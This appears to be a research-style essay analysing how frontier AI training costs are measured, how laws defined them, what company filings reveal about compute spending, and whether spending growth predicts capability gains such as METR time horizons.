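Many readers took DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which is the rental value of one training run, for the full cost of developing the model. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million developing its model, and compared this with the billions that US companies had invested in AI. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% the same day, which erased nearly $600 billion in market value (Kahn, 2025). Investors were reacting to the quality of DeepSeek's models as well as to their cost, so the misreading doesn't explain the whole fall.

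The same confusion appears in research papers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts the cost at a fiftieth of that of comparable models, which implies that those cost $280 million each. By Epoch AI's amortized estimates, no final training run had cost more than $50 million by then, though estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which according to Willison took 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. That is an impressive gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show that a company could build a frontier model from scratch for $5.6 million.

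American developers have published similarly small numbers since. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour, which is a small fraction of what OpenAI spends as a company.

### Where a training run ends

GPT-3's final training run was fairly easy to identify because OpenAI trained the model once on a large body of text. Developers now add further stages, such as reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The developer can stop at almost any point or resume months later, so the end of the run depends partly on when the developer decides to release the model.

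Some reported training costs for reasoning models exclude the cost of training the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and none of the earlier training. Comparing either figure with GPT-3's training cost would wrongly suggest that training costs had collapsed.

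The final run can also be hard to separate from experiments. In one stage of *Olmo 3*, the developers trained four versions of the model with different learning rates (how far each step changes the parameters), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. On a strict definition, only the version they kept belongs to the final run, and the other three are experiments. The whole stage cost about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, which is little compared with the $2.75 million for the full model, but the same question arises with much larger sums at a frontier company. The paper says its training time reflects applying the best recipe, without major new research ideas, and it emphasizes elapsed time because a single dollar figure gives a poor picture of the resources involved.

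Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, causes a different problem, because part of the cost is that of training the other model. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1-series models, as Willison notes, and those had been built on V3's pre-trained version. The $10,000 for V3's last stage doesn't include the cost of training the R1-series models. There is no obviously correct way to divide that cost, because each model helped to produce the other. Counting R1 in full for both would count it twice, and leaving it out makes V3 look cheaper than it was.

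When AI agents carry out research, running them adds another cost that doesn't fit existing categories. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, agents worked on models of biological cells under human direction. At list prices, the project used $4,040 of GPU time and $3,339 of DeepSeek's models to run the agents. A method that counts only training chips and human staff would miss the DeepSeek spending, which is nearly as large as the GPU spending. Another possible yardstick is the price of reaching a given capability. It falls much faster than chip prices, by 5× to 10× a year according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

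### How lawmakers defined the cost

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training, not from what they had actually paid, so a company with its own chips couldn't get under the threshold by counting only what it had paid for them. Fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further for some purpose, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

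The bill's dollar amounts were to rise each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index. This kept the cost threshold constant after inflation, but the amount of compute it could buy would change. By Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $106 million in 2025, so the bill's two tests, 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, almost coincided. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, $100 million plus inflation would buy about 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Because a model had to meet both tests, the bill would have stopped covering some runs of a size it would have covered in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous.

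New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million but defined the cost more tightly. It counted only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates when training began. Published rates tend to be higher than what large customers pay, so using them would have covered somewhat more models. The act's main duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on such runs. Its definition of compute cost did not adjust for inflation.

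Under the act, a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. DeepSeek-V3 cost just over that, but it would not have counted because its teacher models were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

These cost tests never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to SB 53, which California had adopted that September. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use annual revenue above $500 million, instead of training cost, to identify the developers with the heaviest duties. Regulators therefore need an operation count and the company's revenue, and don't have to decide what a chip-hour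 is worth.

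## Company accounts, chip sales and the limits on further growth

Revenue is easier to verify than training cost because it comes from company accounts, and in 2026 outsiders also began to see total compute spending in them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, appeared on 26 October, and an amended version a week later added the third quarter. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for that quarter was $9.863 billion. The quarterly figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. They are still far more precise than reconstructed training costs, but they cover much more than training.

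### What the accounts add

Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year and OpenAI's at 3×. The Anthropic rate roughly matches the company's spending, which rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized $39 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That 91-fold increase implies growth of about 4.2× a year. Sacra's figures for the first nine months of each year, $4.381 billion in 2025 and $18.808 billion in 2026, give 4.3×.

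OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an audited statement for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. It shows revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs, or up to $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. This roughly fits the testimony of OpenAI's president that the $50 billion planned for compute in 2026 was triple the 2025 figure. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI may also pay Microsoft for other things.

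Even exact dollar figures can overstate growth in compute. Anthropic's expense rose by 76% between the second and third quarters, but $5 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term contracts. According to the filing, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The size of the premium isn't public. If it were 50%, and Anthropic had bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, its compute would have grown by just under 50%.

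The two companies also account differently for sales of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all of the revenue from these sales and pays for the chips used to serve these customers, while OpenAI, before 2026, counted 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. Anthropic's total therefore includes a chip cost that wasn't in OpenAI's.

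### How much of the total is training

A company's compute spending covers final training runs, experiments and models it never releases, and running finished models for customers (inference). Few companies say how much goes to each.

| Company and period | All compute | Research and development | Serving customers | Final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | about $0.5 billion |
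| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | less than a third | unknown |

The OpenAI row comes from the Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI estimate, which relies on press reports. Final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, so treating the total as spending on final training runs would overstate that spending by a factor of about 14. Epoch AI took the 2025 figures for Anthropic from reporting by The Information, which was based partly on Anthropic's own projections.

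The most recent breakdown of Anthropic's compute spending comes from its IPO prospectus. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That share was about 40% in 2025, if the two sources define it in the same way. It is surprising that the share didn't rise, because Anthropic's revenue grew several times over between the two periods.

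Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute at three other companies. If Anthropic spent $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, its final runs at those shares would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion, spread over every model it released from that work. This fits the view that a single run has now cost about a billion dollars, but the range is wide and the shares come from other companies.

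### Whether the largest run is still the right unit

The cost of the largest training run has advantages as an indicator. The data go back a decade, each figure corresponds to a particular model whose abilities people can test, and the timeline models require it as an input.

Tracking only the largest training run may now mislead forecasters, because it shows a pause during the fastest expansion so far. The published record hasn't changed since Grok 4, while Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled.

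Research compute, meaning final runs and experiments together, is probably a better series for judging takeoff than the cost of the final run. It would capture the shift from training to experiments that *AI 2027* describes, and it doesn't depend on deciding where a run ends. It should also include the cost of running any AI agents that are speeding up research, which the cost of the final run leaves out. This seems to matter now, because the amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, warns that Anthropic "may imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

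Research compute is limited as an indicator because the data go back only a few years and Google and Meta don't report how much their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI (2026) could only estimate that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

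### Counting chips and data centres

Chip sales provide a check that doesn't depend on what AI developers choose to disclose. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI's sales database draws on financial reports and other company disclosures. A sale appears in the seller's accounts as revenue and usually in the buyer's as an investment, so both companies' auditors would have to miss a false figure. Counting computing power instead of dollars also avoids the distortion from Nvidia's profit margin.

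Data centres are even harder to hide, because a large one needs land, permits and a power connection. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. These estimates also cover places where company accounts are of little help. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2.

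These numbers put an upper limit on a training run at a single site. If SpaceX used all of Colossus 2 for a 100-day run at 35% of peak speed, it would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times as many as Grok 4's training run. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $7 billion. Newer chips offer up to 2.3 times the performance per dollar, which would lower the cost to about $3 billion. One run could therefore cost the $3 billion to $5 billion that Cisco's president gave for a frontier model, but it would need most of the largest known site. A developer could exceed this limit by linking several sites.

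Chip counts don't show how much computing power goes to training, because the same chips are also used to run trained models. Nor can a single "H100-equivalent" figure describe capacity for both uses. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×, since newer chips improved more in memory and communication than in raw speed.

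Training compute has grown 5× a year, twice as fast as chip sales, which have grown 2.5× a year. Longer training runs explain a factor of about 1.4 of that twofold gap. The remaining factor of 1.4 has to come from runs that use a larger share of the world's chips or get more operations out of each chip, for example by using less precise arithmetic. None of these three trends can continue indefinitely. If they all stopped, training compute would grow only as fast as chip sales. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, training costs would then grow about 1.7× a year, compared with 3.5× now.

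### How far spending is from 1% of GDP

Assuming US GDP grew about 4% from 2025, it is about $32 trillion in 2026, so the ceiling of 1% of GDP on spending for a training run is about $320 billion.

| What the money pays for | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run (2025) | $0.5 billion | 0.002% |
| A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 | $3–7 billion | 0.01–0.02% |
| Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | $39 billion | 0.12% |
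| OpenAI's compute, planned for 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | $770 billion | 2.4% |

The last row is Epoch AI's projection of more than $1 trillion in 2027, from *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Hyperscalers are giant cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Part of their spending goes on future capacity and on maintaining existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), not on new chips. The rows also overlap, because AI developers rent much of what the hyperscalers build.

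Single runs thus still cost at most a fiftieth of the ceiling, although the industry's investment has already passed it. The investment needed for hardware limits how much more a single run can cost. A three-month run uses up about 8% of the value of its hardware, so a $320 billion run would need hardware worth about $4 trillion, which is an eighth of US GDP and five times what the hyperscalers will invest in 2026.

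A developer will therefore struggle to pay for hardware long before a training run costs 1% of GDP. Applying the 1% ceiling to the hardware instead is arguably closer to what the Manhattan Project's budget covered. That would allow a $320 billion cluster, which could support a three-month run costing about $26 billion. Spending that grew 3.5× a year from Grok 4 would reach $26 billion in the autumn of 2028, almost two years before it reached Cottier's $233 billion. At 2.4× a year, it would reach $26 billion in early 2030.

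The size of the economy also limits how far spending can grow. In May 2026, Epoch AI put AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, and argued that scaling much further would require AI to transform the economy. Another tenfold increase would bring spending to the equivalent of about 30% of US GDP, more than any investor could justify if the economy were growing at its usual rate.

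### Lead times

Even with unlimited money, developers need time to turn it into working chips. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025, when OpenAI owned or rented about $15 billion worth of compute, and expected this delay to slow growth soon. Epoch estimated how long a project takes at each level of investment.

| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
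| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. This matters because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They pay for one stage and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next, so longer projects mean longer waits between decisions. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2× a year, fast enough to reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated 2035 after accounting for lead times. The gap is about five years because the delays accumulate from stage to stage. A one-off delay of a year for each tenfold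 increase would add less than two years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two orders of magnitude.

That step is the weakest part of the argument, and events since then have gone against it. Anthropic, for example, hasn't waited for results. Rijo reports that it has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Construction has also been faster than expected. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but its dashboard now shows the site reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI had acknowledged that construction could be faster, noting that xAI built its first Colossus in 122 days and that lead times might grow only half as fast as it assumed.

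The lead times look about right. Epoch AI's dashboard gives 2.1 years for a one-gigawatt data centre, which is within the range in the table. But developers now start the next project before the last one has paid off. This removes the delay between projects for as long as investors tolerate the practice, and it makes mistakes more expensive.

Lead times apply to a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years if developers gave those runs a larger share of their chips. The largest run could therefore keep growing quickly for a while after growth in total compute had slowed.

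### How long a run can last

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to this. That share looks too high, because training compute grew 4.8× a year in the same data, and a 1.4× annual increase accounts for only about a fifth of that growth in orders of magnitude.

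Epoch AI estimated how much compute each model's training hardware could have delivered in a full year, then projected when actual training compute would reach that level. Its central estimate is March 2029, and the wider of its two 90% intervals runs from 2026 to 2036. After that point, training compute would grow 3.2× a year instead of 4.8×, unless developers added hardware faster. The estimate relies on only 19 models with available data on both training compute and duration.

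A year is a generous limit. Chips and methods keep improving, so a run that starts earlier has to make do with worse ones. Suppose a developer has chosen a release date and can't upgrade during the run. If a dollar of computation becomes *G* times as effective each year, the result of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to:

*T / G^T*

This is greatest when *T* = 1/ln *G*. If methods improve 3× a year and chips improve 1.49×, *G* is about 4.5 and the best length is eight months. With Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10× a year for methods, the best length falls to between four and five months. Rising budgets shorten it further, because a developer who waits can also afford more chips. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario gives a limit of six months.

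GPT-4.5 probably trained for 90 to 165 days, so run lengths may already be close to the limit. Developers can soften this limit by improving their methods partway through a run. But if runs stopped getting longer, training costs would grow about 2.5× a year instead of 3.5×, and a run would cost $233 billion in early 2032 instead of mid-2030. Forecasters could easily mistake that slowdown for a loss of confidence among investors.

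### Power and chip supply

Getting enough electricity in one place is a bigger problem for developers than its price. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares the power capacity of the world's AI chips to New York State's peak use. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would require growth of 2.5× a year, a little below its recent rate of 3×.

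Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Developers avoid this wait by renting many sites that already have a power connection. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack, a cloud company, arranged five sites with a combined 1.43 gigawatts, each with its own developer or joint venture, so that they could be built in parallel. Companies can serve customers and run experiments with compute spread over several sites. Splitting a single training run is more complicated, but Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several clusters.

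Epoch AI attributes the 2025 chip shortage to limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, rather than to the processors themselves. The supply of Google's chips, at least, has since grown quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than the total in Colossus 2.

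### Who pays for the expansion

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a special company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Anthropic's lease payments repay the chip debt, so Anthropic did not need the full purchase price upfront.

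Much of this financing depends on guarantees from suppliers. Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support for the data centres. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Epoch AI concludes from this that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The argument is good because lenders agreed to much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But Broadcom and Google profit from the chips whose financing they guarantee. If demand for AI fell, they would lose sales just as they had to cover the debts, so the guarantees would be least dependable when lenders had to rely on them.

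Growing revenue from customers is the strongest reply to worries about money. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was 1.72 times its compute expense, including compute for research. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, whereas they used $2 billion in the same period of 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offers about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion.

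This reply works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue. Non-cash items inflate that gap, and 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) reports an operating loss of $8 billion without them. OpenAI's plans still assume heavy borrowing or new investment. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of compute spending, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July, with a projected cash burn of $278 billion.

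Anthropic's margin is also shrinking. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7× a year, faster than training costs have grown over any sustained period. But compute spending grew faster than revenue, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, partly because of a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

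Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic has to pay for its compute even though its customers can leave at any time. The $895.4 billion of commitments is 13 times its revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some of the contracts last up to 20 years, but payments start early. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that deals with SpaceX alone could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

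These contracts make compute spending a slower indicator than it used to be, because developers with multi-year commitments have to keep paying even if progress or sales disappoint. A developer renting chips by the month could cut back right away. Bad news would show up first in revenue and the number of new contracts, and compute spending might keep rising for a year or two afterwards.

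## Whether spending growth predicts gains in capability

Forecasting AI capabilities from compute spending requires an estimate of how much more AI will be able to do as spending rises. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) gives the most explicit one. It uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which is the length of software task that models complete half the time. METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

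### A model in which capability follows compute

The model has two equations. In one, the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y = F(A × C)*

*F* can be almost any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve, where *E* is the compute that developers use for experiments:

*growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β*

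In the model, algorithms improve faster with more experiments, but become harder to improve as they get better. The constants λ and β set the strength of these two effects. The equation leaves out researchers because the model assumes that the chips available for experiments limit research. AI that did researchers' work therefore wouldn't speed up progress in the model, so the model's results aren't evidence against a software-driven takeoff.

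If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles down once *E^λ* and *A^β* grow equally fast. Algorithmic efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, counted in OOMs. The paper calculates that this adjustment takes months rather than years. If training and experiments also take constant shares of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

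*growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute*

Here ε is the number of OOMs the time horizon gains for each OOM of training compute, with algorithms held fixed. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents better algorithms found through experiments. If ε is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred that ε is constant because compute and the time horizon had both grown at constant rates. They then checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its family's models in several sizes with the same methods, so only compute varies within a family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data. They estimated ε at about 0.45,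 which means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

This is useful evidence, but there isn't much of it. The paper estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The slope also gives a rough idea of how much spending contributes on its own. If training budgets grow 3.5× a year and nothing else changes, the time horizon grows 1.8× a year. A seven-month doubling time means growth of 3.3× a year, so rising budgets would contribute just under half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to account for the rest.

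### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the time horizon using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Based on these projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assume that after 2030 it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate, and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as before.

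On the plain trend, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with the slowdown they would do so in 2033. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time, the slowdown delays month-long tasks by seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after compute has slowed. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow further, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

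Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

The paper calls the scenario mainly illustrative, and OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. Capability gains have also sped up, which is a bigger problem for the forecast.

### The record since 2024

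METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows this rate alongside the trends on Epoch AI's dashboard.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× a year | 5× a year |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 6 points a year, non-reasoning models | 14 points a year since September 2024, reasoning models |
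| METR's time horizon | 3.3× a year, 2019–2025 | 10× a year |

Growth in the time horizon is far from strictly proportional to growth in training compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, the time horizon is growing almost twice as fast as before. If the two were proportional, training compute would have to grow about 23× a year instead of 5×.

A fairer test uses all research compute, because that is what the model's final equation contains. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so a time horizon growing 10× a year would require research compute to grow about 10× a year. Epoch AI's growth rates for compute spending, combined with cheaper chips, imply that total compute is growing about 6× a year at Anthropic and 4.5× at OpenAI. Both rates are below 10×, but by less than in the previous test. They are only a rough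 guide to growth in research compute, since the totals include compute for serving customers.

Crediting the difference to algorithms preserves the model's first equation. Whitfill and colleagues calculated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency had been growing 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. The same calculation with a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 30× a year. "Algorithms" here means everything that isn't training compute, so the figure measures how much the model leaves unexplained.

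Outsiders could have missed a recent jump in training compute, because Epoch AI fits one growth rate to the whole period since 2020 and developers have disclosed very little about their runs in 2026. A missed jump is less likely to explain the break in September 2024, when more information was public.

### Whether the speed-up is real

Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same increase in task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both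 are tenfold increases.

This would have made earlier progress look too fast while models were passing through the easy stretch, but it can't explain the recent growth, which happened where Fithian found a nearly linear relation. The horizon was already about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

The growth rate also seems to hold up under other statistical choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR timed stronger people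 on the harder tasks, but this has not been tested. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that results become more sensitive to modelling choices as models get close to solving all the tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

A harder objection is that progress on benchmarks may have sped up more than progress on useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data published by OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. The comparison uses extrapolations rather than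 METR's direct measurements, and everyday research tasks are messier than test tasks. Still, the messy tasks matter more for forecasting when AI will transform the economy.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. The capabilities index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had all accelerated. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that kind of work. The acceleration may therefore be strongest where a computer can check the answer, though WeirdML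 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Where the extra progress could have come from

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the cause of the speed-up, because it works best on tasks with checkable answers. It could also raise capability quickly without adding much to total training cost, because it started so small. DeepSeek's training of R1 cost 29 times as much as the last stage of training V3, yet it added only about 5% to the cost of the base model. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a training run, it can grow only as fast as the run does. If it caused the speed-up, progress should then slow down. METR's latest doubling time shows no sign of this yet.

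Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Developers pay for that compute when customers use the model, so it isn't counted as training spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At a growth rate of 5× a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A single gain of this size would explain why reasoning models started from a higher level, but not why they kept improving faster. To keep improving faster, they would have to keep using more compute per task or keep getting better at using it.

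Epoch AI could not separate these two explanations because reinforcement learning, heavier use of compute when answering, and written-out reasoning all spread within a few months of each other. These three changes are also closely connected, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well.

The evidence for gains from better data is weaker. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by at most a factor of three, while one newer dataset gave a tenfold gain, according to its developers. Gains of that size could matter a great deal if they came every year, but nobody has shown that they do.

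AI may also be speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty as roughly 1.3× to 3×. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for the cause. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have.

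AI-assisted research at Anthropic since October 2025 can't explain the speed-up in capability that began in September 2024. Any effect it has had comes on top of that speed-up, because METR's comparison period already includes a year of reasoning models. Epoch AI's dashboard still fits a single straight line to the best scores since September 2024, which suggests that the newer speed-up is either confined to Anthropic or too recent to stand out. If METR is right, though, the slowdown forecast's most important assumption no longer holds. Research labour would matter, and developers would be buying some of it by running AI agents.

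Reinforcement learning combined with more compute at inference seems to best explain the 2024 break. Most of the candidate explanations still involve spending, but little of it goes to the part of training that older cost estimates covered. Growth in research and inference spending may therefore predict capability better than the cost of the final training run, although the data cover too short a period to test this properly.

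### The price of a fixed capability

Another way to relate spending to capability is to hold capability fixed and measure how its cost changes. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. This figure covers the cost of running models and excludes the cost of training them.

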